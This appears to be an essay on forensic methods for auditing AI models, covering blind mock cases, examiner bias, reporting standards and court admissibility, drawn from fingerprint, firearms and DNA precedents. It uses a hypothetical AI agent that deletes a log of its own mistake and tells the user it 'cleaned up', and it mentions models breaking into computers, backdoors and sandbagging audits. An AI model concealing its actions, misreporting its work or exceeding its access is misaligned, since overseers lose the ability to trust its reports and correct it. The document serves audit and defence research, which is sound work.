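loss = −ln(probability the detector gave to the correct answer)

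A detector that assigns every model a 50% probability of containing a backdoor has an average log loss of 0.69. One that assigns a clean model a 99% probability has a loss of 4.6 on that model. Log loss therefore penalizes confident false accusations much more than hesitant ones, which makes it better suited to forensic work than simple accuracy.

With 100 test models, about half of them clean, a detector could clear every clean model and still have a false positive rate of up to 5.8%. The prior odds of a backdoor would also usually be much lower in a real case than in this test set, where about half the models are backdoored.

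Withholding the models prevented teams from memorising them, but the organisers had produced the released and withheld models in much the same way. A detector could do well on both sets by learning the organisers' habits, such as frequent use of polygons, but it might then fail against an attacker with different habits. Repeated submissions also weaken the protection, since a team that submits 100 versions and keeps the best one has partly fitted it to the hidden set. Later rounds added other kinds of model, including language models, which made it harder to succeed by recognising one type of backdoor.

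The exercises differ in what they hid and from whom:

| | Answer hidden | Examiner unaware of the test | Cases withheld from tool builders | Innocent cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston firearms programme | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's 2025 audit | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| *AuditBench* | Yes | No | Not since its release | No |
| *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
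| TrojAI, first round | Yes | Irrelevant to software | Yes | Yes, about half |

No examiner in the AI exercises believed that the case was real. If auditors of models behave like Houston's examiners, some will be more cautious in an exercise than with a paying client. They might just as well be bolder, because they succeed in the exercise by finding the hidden objective, and a false accusation harms nobody.

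### A blind programme for a model laboratory

A laboratory that examines 240 models or incidents a year for developers, litigants and regulators could match Houston's rate by adding 12 mock cases.

#### Who prepares the cases

The people who prepare the mock cases should not examine models or report to anyone who does. They would build each case, write down the correct answer and the evidence for it, and give a time-stamped copy to an outside body before submitting the case. They should also decide beforehand whether the case contains enough information for a conclusion. Otherwise a manager can decide later that every inconclusive result was justified.

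Someone outside the examining team must also intercept the finished report so that a mock finding that a company stole a model does not reach a regulator. Any model with a working backdoor must stay in the laboratory.

#### The mix of positives and negatives

In Houston, 386 comparisons involved the same gun and only 143 involved different guns, so examiners had few opportunities to make a false identification. A laboratory whose findings may support accusations should use more negatives than positives. Eight of its 12 yearly cases might be negatives, and most of these should be easy to mistake for positives. Examples include similar models from different developers, a model with an odd but harmless behaviour, or a session of authorised file deletion.

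At eight negative mock cases a year, the laboratory would need 37 years to collect the 299 error-free cases that support a false positive rate below 1%. It should therefore measure its error rates in open tests with hundreds of known cases, and use mock cases to check whether its examiners behave the same way when they think a case is real. If examiners return inconclusive results on 10% of mock cases and 40% of comparable open ones, the open test doesn't reliably predict how they handle casework. Ten laboratories that pooled their mock cases could reach 299 negatives in under four years, though the combined rate might hide a high error rate at one of them.

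#### Disguising the cases

Houston's examiners noticed details unrelated to the marks they were supposed to compare, such as a gun that smelled too old. In an AI case, similar clues might be a model with a strange file name, a training date that doesn't fit the client's story, or logs with no typing errors. Mock cases should arrive through the normal intake process with the usual missing documents. A real client could agree to submit some of them under its own name.

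Fine-tuning itself is the most serious unintended clue. If every model with the property being tested for has been briefly fine-tuned and every control model comes straight from its developer, an examiner can get a perfect score by detecting the fine-tuning. The control models therefore need the same amount of fine-tuning on harmless material.

Disguises also have to work on the model under examination and any AI system that helps examine it. An AI examiner may detect that the supposed client doesn't exist, especially if it can search the web.

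The laboratory can test how well its mock cases are disguised. It could give a former examiner 20 old case files, ten real and ten mock, and ask which are which. It should also have current examiners record how likely they think each case is to be a test, before they learn any answers. Houston's gift cards served much the same purpose, but a record for every case would show how often examiners suspect real ones. The laboratory could then report results separately for cases that examiners did and did not suspect.

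#### When to publish the results

Examiners need to learn about their mistakes fairly soon, but telling them about each mock case immediately would help them recognise the next one. The laboratory could explain serious errors at once and release the other answers every six months. It should publish its totals every year, whatever the results, and include the number of mock cases that examiners recognised. Outsiders can check the totals against the answers the laboratory lodged in advance, so it can't leave out unfavourable cases unnoticed.

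The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Final Report on Complaint* recommends that firearms laboratories stop presenting error rates from black-box studies as a measure of accuracy in a particular case. Once the data exist, each laboratory would instead publish a table showing how often its own procedure led to an identification, an inconclusive result or an elimination when the true answer was "same source" and when it was "different source". The commission uses Houston's blind results as an example. This format would also suit laboratories that examine AI models. They could publish a separate table for each type of claim, since success with claims about a model's origin is no evidence that a laboratory can detect lying.

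### Can a laboratory afford this, and keep it secret?

Houston ran its blind testing programme without substantially increasing its budget, according to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, but it already had a quality division. Small laboratories without one would struggle to do the same. Most firms that audit AI models are probably in that position, so it would make more sense for an outside body to prepare mock cases for several firms than for each to run its own programme.

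The cost also depends heavily on the claim. Origin cases are cheap because developers have published many models with documented parents, so the laboratory only has to check the documents and disguise the files. Planting a text or a backdoor requires some fine-tuning, which is affordable for small and medium-sized models. Convincing cases of concealment are the most expensive, since someone has to establish that the model was concealing something. For the largest commercial models, only the developer may be able to do the training. An outside body would then have to supervise the developer's staff, or the laboratory would have to test its examiners on smaller models and acknowledge that the results may not apply to larger ones.

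Test models are harder to keep secret than test bullets, because a model file can leak in full and anyone can compare it with public models. An examiner who finds that a client's model matches a well-known test model will immediately know that the case is a test. An AI examiner may also have seen a published test case in its training data. A laboratory should therefore use each case only a few times, retire it once the answer is public, and keep secret both the model and the method used to build it. TrojAI's experience suggests that laboratories should also change the method, and preferably the people who design it.

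Examiners will still know that mock cases exist, but this does little harm as long as they can't tell which cases are mock. It may even help, because examiners who think any case could be a test have a reason to treat them all with the same care. Houston told its examiners about the programme from the start, and most of them never identified a test.

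## Examiner bias and independence

Blind tests can show how often examiners make mistakes, but the remedy depends on the cause. One cause is contextual bias, in which case information that the method does not need influences an examiner's judgement. For example, a fingerprint examiner who learns that a suspect has confessed may then see a match in a smudged print, even though the confession has no bearing on the ridges. Similarly, an auditor who has just read how a model deleted a log file may interpret an ambiguous feature as "concealment".

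Contextual bias pushes an examiner's mistakes toward the conclusion that the context suggests, and it can push several examiners the same way at once. Random error, such as reading the same smudge differently on different days, produces mistakes in both directions. Contextual bias also differs from dishonesty, because the examiner sincerely believes the finding, and from incompetence, because it affects skilled and careful people. Dror (2025) argues in *Biased and Biasing* that experience can make it worse, since experts rely more heavily on what they expect to see.

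### Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint

In March 2004 terrorists bombed trains in Madrid, and Spanish police sent the FBI images of fingerprints from a plastic bag. *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, a report by the US Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, explains how the FBI then identified the wrong man. An examiner marked seven features on one print, places where a ridge ended or split in two, and searched a database of more than 47 million people. Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, was one of the closest candidates. The examiner declared a match, two colleagues agreed, and a court affidavit called it a "100% identification". Spanish police later traced the print to someone else. Mayfield spent 14 days in custody and received a formal apology, according to a later report by the same office.

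The seven original marks record what the examiner saw before he had a suspect. After seeing Mayfield's print, he changed five of them, each time to fit Mayfield better. The true source's print later showed that four of those five had been right the first time. He then charted 15 points of agreement. Ten were real features on which the two men's fingers happened to be similar. The other five did not exist on the true source's finger, and none of them was among the original seven. The watchdog called this circular reasoning, because the examiner had used Mayfield's print to decide what was in the smudge and then counted the result as evidence that the smudge was Mayfield's.

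The error started with the database search, though, not with bias. A search of a huge database returns the closest candidates whether or not the right person is in it, so it is very effective for finding the innocent people most likely to fool an examiner. One fingerprint expert told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that he had seen 25 to 30 wrong identifications while serving on a certification board, and that all but one involved candidates from a computer search. An auditor who searches a dictionary of features for the best fit to a suspicious act runs a similar risk.

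Mayfield is a Muslim, and some people suspected that his religion had influenced the match. The laboratory didn't know his religion when it made the identification. By the time the Spanish police disagreed in April, the examiners had learned that he was Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. The watchdog concluded that this knowledge probably contributed to the laboratory's failure to reconsider. The laboratory told colleagues that it was "absolutely confident" instead of finding out why the Spanish disagreed.

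The checks on the first examiner didn't work either. The second examiner knew the first one's answer, but the watchdog could not establish that this caused his mistake, partly because he left no notes and declined an interview. A unit chief who also reviewed the match admitted that his respect for the other two had biased him. A court-appointed expert whom Mayfield's own lawyers had selected also agreed with the FBI; he had no reason to please it, but he knew its conclusion.

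The consequences could have gone well beyond one man. In a separate assessment of the laboratory's response to the error, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports that the laboratory began reviewing the cases of death row prisoners whose convictions or sentences might rest on its fingerprint identifications.

### What the experiments found

In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2005) covertly retested five fingerprint examiners on pairs of prints that the same examiners had declared to be matches five years earlier. They falsely told the examiners that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched to Mayfield, and told them to ignore this background. Four of the five changed their answers, three to a definite non-match and one to too little information to decide. The study had no control group, so we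 can't tell how many would have changed their answers anyway.

Dror and Charlton then ran a version with a control. Six examiners each judged eight pairs of prints that they had judged in real cases years before, four as matches and four as exclusions. Half the pairs came with no details about the case. The other half came with a routine detail suggesting that the examiner's earlier answer was wrong, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime. The examiners changed four of 24 answers when they were given a detail and two of 24 when they weren't.

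*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* cites the 17% figure as an early demonstration of contextual bias. The 8% figure, the rate at which examiners changed their minds without any story, matters just as much. If the stories had no effect, at least four of the six changes would still fall on the pairs with stories about a third of the time. All four of those changes also moved away from a match. In 12 attempts, an incriminating story never turned an exclusion into an identification. The experiment is therefore better evidence that examiners are inconsistent than that stories produce false matches.

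In *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, Dror and Hampikian (2011) studied a mixed DNA sample from a gang rape. One attacker had named other men in return for a lighter sentence, and prosecutors needed corroboration before they could use his testimony. The original analysts concluded that they could not exclude one of the men he had named. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data, without this background, to 17 analysts at one accredited laboratory. Twelve excluded the man, four found the data inconclusive, and one agreed with the original analysts.

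The 17 analysts followed the same guidelines, so their disagreement shows that interpreting a DNA mixture takes judgement. It is weaker evidence of bias, because analysts weren't randomly assigned to hear the story, and the original analysts may have had different training or followed different rules. Analysts still use judgement when they report a number. Dror and Hampikian cite research at NIST in which laboratories given identical data calculated figures from 1 in 434,600 to 1 in 1.18 quadrillion for the same profile.

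In *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, Curley, Munro and colleagues make several of these criticisms. They object to the small samples and lack of control groups, and doubt that some of the experiments resemble casework. They also argue that irrelevant information doesn't always lead to error.

A larger experiment by Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, gives them some support. The researchers showed 195 members of the public videos of people walking down a corridor. After each video, participants saw a face and judged whether it belonged to the same person. For some videos, they first read what someone with superior face-recognition skills had supposedly decided. When the face did match, being told so made participants more accurate, more confident and faster. But they improved by following a correct hint, and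 a second opinion formed that way adds little to the first.

The same paper cites a review that found signs of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. That review and the record of Mayfield's case are enough to justify precautions that take little effort, but they don't show how many real findings context has changed.

### Controlling the order of information

The cheapest precaution would be to ask examiners to ignore irrelevant facts. Dror argues that willpower doesn't work, and that trying to suppress a bias can strengthen it. Linear sequential unmasking controls when the examiner learns each fact instead. For a fingerprint, it might work like this:

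1. A case manager, who won't do the comparison, removes anything the examiner doesn't need, such as a confession.
2. The examiner receives only the print from the crime scene, marks its features and notes how clear each one is.
3. The examiner saves these notes so that nobody can alter them unnoticed.
4. The examiner receives the suspect's print and compares the two, recording any change to the original notes and the reason for it.
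5. The case manager releases any other relevant facts one at a time.

An expanded version of the method ranks the facts for the last step by how objective, relevant and biasing they are. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a handwriting expert, who should study the letters in a disputed document before seeing any of the suspect's writing.

Krane, who helped devise sequential unmasking, says examiners should look at the evidence first "and write those conclusions down". In Mayfield's case, FBI policy did not require the examiner to record his initial analysis, and his seven marks survived only because he had to enter them for the database search. With full notes, a reviewer could have seen that same day that he had changed five of them to fit the suspect's print.

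### When an examiner needs the story

Forensic scientists have argued for years about how much context to withhold from examiners. Risinger, Thompson and Jamieson (2014), in *Regarding Champod, editorial*, replied to a warning that research focused mainly on bias would "paralyse forensic science". Undark's *When does context become bias?* (2025) reports that the Sydney Declaration, a 2022 statement by 16 forensic scientists, reopened the dispute.

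Examiners need some context. A fingerprint examiner should know that a print came from a crumpled plastic bag, because the surface affects how the ridges appear. A pathologist may need to know where a body was found to interpret its injuries. But examiners don't always need this context at the start. The pathologist can examine the body and record the injuries before hearing what witnesses say happened. Sequential unmasking permanently withholds only facts that the task never requires, such as a suspect's confession.

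Knowing about a confession might make an examiner more accurate, since people who confess are often guilty. But the court will hear about the confession too, so it can unknowingly count the confession twice. Suppose a fingerprint comparison has a likelihood ratio of 5 and a confession has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the two are independent, together they multiply the odds of guilt by 50. If the examiner lets the confession influence the comparison and reports a ratio of 50, the court will multiply by 10 again and reach 500.

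*Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023) describes a more formal version of this argument by the legal scholar William Thompson. In his model, irrelevant information that lowers the similarity an examiner requires for a match can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

### Choices in an analysis of a model

Dror uses the term "forensic degrees of freedom" for the room a method leaves for an examiner's discretion. A fingerprint examiner has some when deciding whether a blur is the end of a ridge. An examiner of a model's internals has far more:

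- **Method.** *Mechanist* (2026) describes a library of 32 methods for studying a model's mechanisms, in 11 families.
- **Level.** The examiner can look at one neuron, a feature or a whole layer. *Position* (2026) warns that if a neuron's role is unstable, a label on it describes an accident of implementation.
- **Material.** The examiner chooses which prompts to run and which words of the transcript to measure.
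- **Threshold and label.** The examiner decides how much activity counts and what to call it.
- **Stopping point.** *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that an analysis can find a real cause of some behaviour without finding the others. An examiner who stops at the first incriminating cause may never see an innocent one.

Three layers, four passages, five features and two thresholds allow 120 different analyses. An examiner who runs all of them can correct for the number of tests, but one who has read the transcript may run only the analysis that the transcript made look promising. The results don't show that a different transcript would have led to a different choice, so there is no list of tests to correct for.

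Examiner bias is a concern in the Mythos Preview analysis because Anthropic's researchers chose some features after reading the transcripts. Features chosen that way can suggest an accusation, but they are a poor test of it on the same transcripts.

### One incident, with and without a plan

Suppose an AI agent makes a mistake while moving a company's database. It deletes the log file that recorded the mistake and tells the user it has "cleaned up". The company alleges concealment, and two examiners analyse the session independently.

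One examiner reads the whole transcript and finds it damning. She tries an early layer, finds nothing of interest, and moves to a later one, where a feature labelled "hiding information" is most active when the model writes "cleaned up". A second examiner has read a one-line description of the allegation but not the transcript. Before receiving any activations, he writes down what he will measure and what result would support the allegation.

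| | No plan | Plan fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | The second one tried | The one that did best on cases with known answers |
| Feature | The most suspicious one active in the session | "Hiding information", plus "routine maintenance" as a rival |
| Passage | The words "cleaned up" | From the deletion to the end of the message |
| Comparison | Ordinary transcripts | 200 sessions in which the user had asked for a log to be deleted |
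| Result | Higher than in 99% of the comparison | Higher than in 82% of the comparison |
| Finding | The model was representing concealment | Inconclusive |

Both examiners measured the same peak, and both percentages are correct. The first examiner's comparison shows that deleting a log is unusual, which nobody disputed. The second examiner's comparison shows that 36 of the 200 authorised deletions (18%) produced a peak at least as high. He had set a limit of 5% beforehand, so he couldn't raise it after seeing the result. If the peak had been higher than those in all 200 sessions, his finding would have been much harder to dismiss than the first examiner's.

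*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for such limits in research on small language models. If researchers set a numerical bar before an analysis, they can't quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one. The paper credits this practice with three of its most useful results, including the finding that a common shortcut for estimating how much a component matters tended to give the opposite of the measured effect late in training. This is one project's account of its own work, so it can't show how much plans reduce false findings in general.

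A plan can also miss something nobody expected, such as a feature that represents fear of being shut down. The second examiner can explore freely once he has reported the planned result, as long as he labels what he finds as exploratory. He can then restart the model from just before the deletion, let it continue 100 times, and test the new idea on those runs under a new plan.

### Keeping the transcript from the examiner

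Sequential unmasking is harder to apply to models because the evidence overlaps with the context that could bias the examiner. An examiner can analyze a fingerprint without reading the suspect's confession, but a model's activations come from the same transcript that suggests misconduct, and an examiner can't sensibly interpret a burst of activity without knowing which words produced it.

The case manager can still release the information in stages. The examiner would first describe each feature from unrelated texts, without seeing its existing label, and save the description. Software would then score the disputed session and the comparison sessions, and the examiner would see the scores under random code numbers. The examiner would then read short passages from all the sessions in mixed order and judge what the model was doing in each. The case manager would identify the disputed session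 and release the full transcript only after the examiner had made these judgments.

Mixing the disputed passage with innocent ones works like a police line-up. If the examiner finds concealment in the disputed passage and in half of the innocent ones, the finding is weak evidence. The examiner may still recognize the disputed passage if it is unusually dramatic, so the case manager should choose comparison sessions that are also dramatic.

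### AI systems as examiners

AI systems already make many of an examiner's choices. *Mechanist* describes one that selects interpretability methods, designs experiments and adapts the analysis when a method fails. This flexibility is useful in research, but in a dispute an AI examiner could run hundreds of analyses overnight, switching methods until one works, so the laboratory should log every attempt.

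According to Dror, it is a fallacy to think that using AI is enough to protect against bias. The name a language model gives a feature depends on the examples it receives, and a model that drafts a report usually receives the accusation in its instructions. Researchers have also found that language models acting as judges can favour their own writing, or change their verdict when two answers swap places. This matters when a developer uses one of its models to sort transcripts from another, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

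Software output can also bias people. Curley and colleagues cite an experiment in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to make a false match with a candidate near the top of a computer-generated list. They also describe research in which made-up answers from face-recognition software changed people's judgements, even though the researchers had told them to disregard the answers. An auditor who opens a list of features ranked by how suspicious they seem faces much the same risk, and shuffling the list would be easy.

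Contextual bias is much easier to measure in an AI examiner than in a person, because a fresh copy has no memory of the case. A laboratory could have two fresh copies examine each of 100 innocent sessions, one given a neutral summary and the other an accusation. If the examiner reports concealment in 8 sessions with the neutral summary and 23 with the accusation, the accusation has added 15 false findings. The laboratory should repeat the test whenever it changes the examiner's model or instructions.

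If the first examiner is an AI model, another copy of that model makes a poor second examiner. The two copies share the same blind spots, so their agreement is closer to one opinion than two.

### Developers, rivals and paid experts

An examiner who knows nothing about the facts of a case may still have a reason to prefer one answer. Dror describes a tendency among experts to reach conclusions that favour the side that hired them. Giving the examiner case information in stages does little to prevent this if the examiner knows who is paying.

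Developers have the strongest case for examining their own models. They have the exact weights, know how they trained the model and have built tools for it, while outside evaluators may get less than a week. But developers also have an interest in the result, because an alarming finding could lead to a fine or a delayed release. Such a finding can also benefit them by advertising how good their tools are.

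The FBI's first explanations for the Mayfield error show how an institution with a stake in the outcome can give a wrong explanation without lying. Officials blamed a poor-quality image and the FBI's lack of access to the original plastic bag. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General rejected both explanations because the image was good enough to avoid the error and the examiners hadn't thought they needed the bag when they declared the match. It attributed the explanation about the image mainly to a misunderstanding between examiners and managers, but noted that this explanation was attractive for the FBI. Anthropic's first account of its models' break-ins, that the models believed everything was simulated, was also the more comfortable one for the company, which to its credit withdrew it.

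Rivals have the opposite interest and usually know less. Ko Suk-hyun, for example, accused Upstage before running a simple control, though Ko's company later published that control, which undermined the accusation. An accuser's motive doesn't make a measurement wrong, so it makes more sense to ask a rival for its code and comparison models than to dismiss its claim because it is a rival.

Independence from the parties also does not guarantee an independent judgment. The court's expert in the Mayfield case was independent of the FBI and still repeated its mistake. The Spanish police examined the print themselves and disagreed, even though the FBI had already told them its answer. An outside auditor who begins by reading the developer's report may be independent of the developer without reaching an independent conclusion.

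### Dividing the work

An investigation can use a developer's access to a model without letting the developer decide what counts as evidence. An outside examiner would write the analysis plan and give a third party a time-stamped copy before receiving any results. The developer's engineers could advise on which layers and tools work, as long as their advice is recorded. The engineers would then run the examiner's code on the model and return the complete output.

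The outside examiner has to be able to check the output of the analysis. The case manager could include some sessions whose results are already known, so that missing or altered results would stand out. For a smaller model, or one with public weights, the examiner could rerun the analysis. With a large commercial model, an observer may have to watch the developer's engineers run it.

A second examiner should then work from the same data without knowing the first one's result. If a laboratory asks for a second opinion only when the first examiner finds concealment, the second examiner can infer that result from the request. The laboratory should therefore seek second opinions on some inconclusive and negative findings too. Both examiners should submit their conclusions before they discuss them.

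Verifiers also have to be free to disagree with examiners. The FBI unit chief who reviewed the Mayfield match told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that he had never had to resolve a dispute between an examiner and a verifier, although his unit had made thousands of identifications since he took charge in 2001. The first examiners may have been very careful, but verifiers may also have seldom felt able to disagree, particularly because policy required them to take any disagreement to a supervisor.

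When the parties to a dispute pay for experts, an intermediary could hire the experts without telling them which side is paying. This will often fail because AI auditing is a small field and an expert can guess the client from the model. A court or regulator could instead appoint the second examiner and split the bill between the parties.

Guarding against examiner bias takes time, which a developer may not have when a model is attacking somebody's computers. The people responding to the emergency should read everything and act on any leads they find. If the developer later wants to claim that the model was concealing something, it should give that question to people who weren't involved in the response.

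## Reporting, disclosure and the standard of proof for each use

An examiner who has guarded against bias can still overstate the result when reporting it. The FBI's hair review showed that this can happen even when the comparison is sound.

### Wording a conclusion

An expert who testifies that a model's weights "could only have come from" a rival's model has the same problem as the firearms examiners who used to tell juries that a bullet came from one gun "to the exclusion of all others". To know that, an examiner would have to compare the bullet with every other gun, or know how often different guns leave marks this similar. Examiners could do neither, and the US Justice Department now forbids its own examiners to use the "exclusion" phrase or to claim a zero error rate.

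Milder wording can also mislead. The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE) defines a match partly by the remote "likelihood" that another tool made the mark. When Maryland's highest court criticised the method in 2023, AFTE replied that "likelihood" here is a synonym for "opportunity" and has no statistical meaning, which few jurors would guess.

"Consistent with" literally means only that the evidence doesn't rule the claim out. Any blue car is consistent with a witness's report of a blue getaway car. But the psychologists Dawn McQuiston-Surrett and Michael Saks found that lay people gave such terms much more weight than forensic dentists' own definitions did. This is understandable, since people assume an expert wouldn't mention a finding that meant so little. An auditor who writes that activations were "consistent with deception" should therefore also state what else the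 activations are consistent with and how often they look the same in honest sessions.

Many European laboratories attach fixed phrases to likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable a finding is under one explanation than under another. The table gives the scale that ENFSI, the European network of forensic institutes, published in 2015. The last column shows how a ratio at the top of each range changes the odds of a claim that starts at 1 to 1,000.

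| Likelihood ratio | Support for the claim | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Weak | 1 to 100 |
| 10–100 | Moderate | 1 to 10 |
| 100–1,000 | Moderately strong | Even |
| 1,000–10,000 | Strong | 10 to 1 |
| 10,000–1,000,000 | Very strong | 1,000 to 1 |
| Over 1,000,000 | Extremely strong | Above 1,000 to 1 |

On this scale, the ratio of roughly 5.4 for the resemblance between Pangu and Qwen is "weak support".

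A shared scale keeps examiners from using "strong" to mean different things, but readers may still misunderstand it. In experiments by Kristy Martire and colleagues, people told that evidence weakly supported the prosecution sometimes became less inclined to believe the prosecution. A number avoids some of that confusion but can look more precise than it is, as a ratio of 5.4 does when it comes from 27 pairs of models. The best report would give the counts, then the ratio with its uncertainty, then the phrase from the scale. If nobody has measured how often the finding occurs in innocent cases, the examiner has no basis for choosing a phrase.

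### One sentence at three strengths

Suppose an auditor writes of the AI agent that deleted a log file while moving a database: "The model knew it was breaking the rules and hid the evidence." Depending on what the auditor had done, any of these versions might be defensible (the figures are invented):

- **As a lead:** "A feature labelled 'hiding information' was more active during the deletion than in 99% of ordinary sessions. We have not checked how active it is when a user asks the model to delete a log."
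- **As measured support:** "The feature was more active than in any of 200 sessions in which the user had asked for the deletion. It was at least as active in 45 of 100 sessions in which test models hid an action. On a cautious estimate, this result is about 30 times more probable if the model was hiding something than if it was following such a request."
- **As a causal finding:** "We restarted the model 100 times from just before the deletion and offered it an equally easy method that kept the log. It still deleted the log in 84 runs. Suppressing the feature reduced this to 22, while suppressing 20 unrelated directions made little difference. Together with its message to the user, this is good evidence that the model acted to keep the user from seeing the log."

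The 30 is 45% divided by 1.5%, the highest false positive rate consistent with 200 error-free sessions at 95% confidence. It compares two explanations, that the model was hiding something and that it was obeying a request. A careless model might also delete a log nobody asked it to delete, and the 200 sessions don't test that explanation. None of the three versions uses the word "knew", because even the causal experiment shows only what the model was trying to bring about, and it could have had that aim without representing the deletion as against the rules.

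### What an opponent needs to check a finding

A carefully worded finding may still be wrong, so the other side needs enough material to look for the mistake:

- The exact model version, identified by a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anything in the file does. The opponent also needs the system prompt, the sampling settings and the type of hardware, because a tiny rounding difference can send a long session down another path.
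- The code that recorded the activations and calculated the result, including the probe or autoencoder itself.
- The disputed transcript, the data used to build the probe, and all the comparison sessions.
- The thresholds, with proof of when the examiner chose them.
- Every analysis the examiner ran, including those that found nothing.
- Access to run the method again and to run new tests.

Examiners will probably be most reluctant to disclose their failed analyses, which are also the hardest for an opponent to reconstruct. An automatic log of every run would keep these analyses on record with little extra work.

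Access to the model matters because an opponent's best argument may be a control that the examiner never thought of, like the one that undermined the accusation over Solar Open. Anyone could run that control because the weights were public. With a closed model, only the developer can run such a control unless someone orders it to give others access.

### Trade secrets and DNA software

Courts have dealt with a similar problem in DNA evidence. When a sample contains several people's DNA, laboratories use software to calculate a likelihood ratio for each suspect. Some owners of that software have refused to show defendants the source code.

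In 2016 Valerie Caproni, a federal judge in New York, ordered the city's laboratory to give a defendant the code of its Forensic Statistical Tool. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program dropped some data from its calculations, a step the laboratory had not described when it published the method. The laboratory maintained that its results were sound. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered Cybergenetics to disclose the code of its program TrueAllele under a confidentiality order. The company had offered a much more restricted inspection, although its founder estimated that reading the program's 170,000 lines would take about eight and a half years. In 2015 a California appeals court had ruled against disclosing TrueAllele's code.

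The companies' best argument is that if a program gives the right answer on hundreds of mixtures from known people, a defendant learns more from those results than from reading the code. But tests cover only the conditions somebody thought to test, and an error may affect only unusual samples. Reading the code can show an expert which samples to try.

The argument for testing is stronger for AI models, because nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads code. A defendant could do almost nothing with a printout of the weights, but a week of running experiments on the model could be decisive. The defendant would also need to read the examiner's own code, which is usually short and has little commercial value, so there is seldom a good reason to keep it secret.

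Weights are valuable, and a thief could misuse a dangerous model, so the opponent's expert could work on the developer's own machines, under a confidentiality order, and take away results but not weights. A developer that refuses this arrangement should not rely on evidence from inside its model. If the developer is the accused party and refuses access, a court or regulator should be able to hold the refusal against it, or secrecy would become a complete defence. Rivals might make flimsy accusations to look inside a competitor's model, so an accuser should first have to produce some properly controlled evidence from outside the model.

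### What American courts require

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to assess scientific evidence before a jury hears it. It listed factors they might consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential error rate;
- whether standards control how people use it;
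- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it.

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires an expert's opinion to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of them to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has stated that the party offering the expert must show the judge that the opinion more likely than not meets these requirements. Furman (2026), who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had treated the requirements as questions of weight, letting the jury hear the evidence and decide how far to trust it. Under the amended rule, a judge who is not persuaded that a deception probe probably works on long coding sessions should exclude testimony that relies on it for such a session.

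Courts may still apply the rule differently. The petitioner in *Sommerville v. Union Carbide* argued to the Supreme Court that two federal appeals courts leave every challenge to an expert's factual basis to the jury, while five others require the judge to decide first. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had urged the Court to hear the case, but reports that it declined to do so in May 2026 (*Sommerville v. Union Carbide Corp*, 2026).

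Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so it doesn't cover software output offered without an expert witness. Suppose a technician who knows nothing about interpretability prints out an activation verbalizer's phrase, "cleanup to avoid detection", and a lawyer offers the printout as evidence. The technician gives no opinion, and nobody can cross-examine the verbalizer. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's requirements to such output.

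In the version Furman sets out, the party offering AI output would ordinarily have to call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. Under the explanatory note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, but validation studies showing a low error rate could overcome that objection.

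The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the Justice Department called it "likely to create problems where few problems currently exist", while some litigators warned that judges were already accepting AI evidence at face value. Others feared the cost of technical experts. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but held it back for further study, and its parent committee did the same in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

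The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is necessary, as LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* explains. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that the rule was more than three years from taking effect in any form. For now, a judge who receives the technician's printout must apply the existing rules.

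### How courts have limited toolmark testimony

After a shooting at an Oregon nightclub in 2018, police collected cartridge cases and later seized a Taurus pistol from the home of Odell Adams. A state examiner reported that the Taurus had fired the cases, and a second examiner agreed. The jury acquitted Adams of attempted murder and assault but convicted him of weapons and property offences. In May 2025 the Oregon Court of Appeals reversed those convictions in *State v. Adams*, concluding that the state had not shown the examiners' method to be scientifically valid (Egan, 2025).

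Each examiner had to decide whether two sets of marks were in "sufficient agreement", as AFTE's rules require. Each asked whether the agreement exceeded the closest resemblance he or she had ever seen between marks from different guns, and whether it was consistent with the agreement between two test shots from the Taurus. The answer to the first question depends on the examiner's memory, which nobody else can consult. The court reasoned that even if two examiners reach the same conclusion, neither is repeating the other's test, because each applies a private standard.

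The court took much of its reasoning from Michael Mosman, a federal judge who had excluded similar evidence from an earlier trial of Adams over the same gun. Mosman imagined an academy for detecting forged art. Its graduates use X-rays and carbon dating, publish in their own journal and wrongly call an original a forgery only 2% of the time. But after the laboratory work, they decide by listening to an inner voice. Such an academy could satisfy a superficial reading of the *Daubert* factors without doing science.

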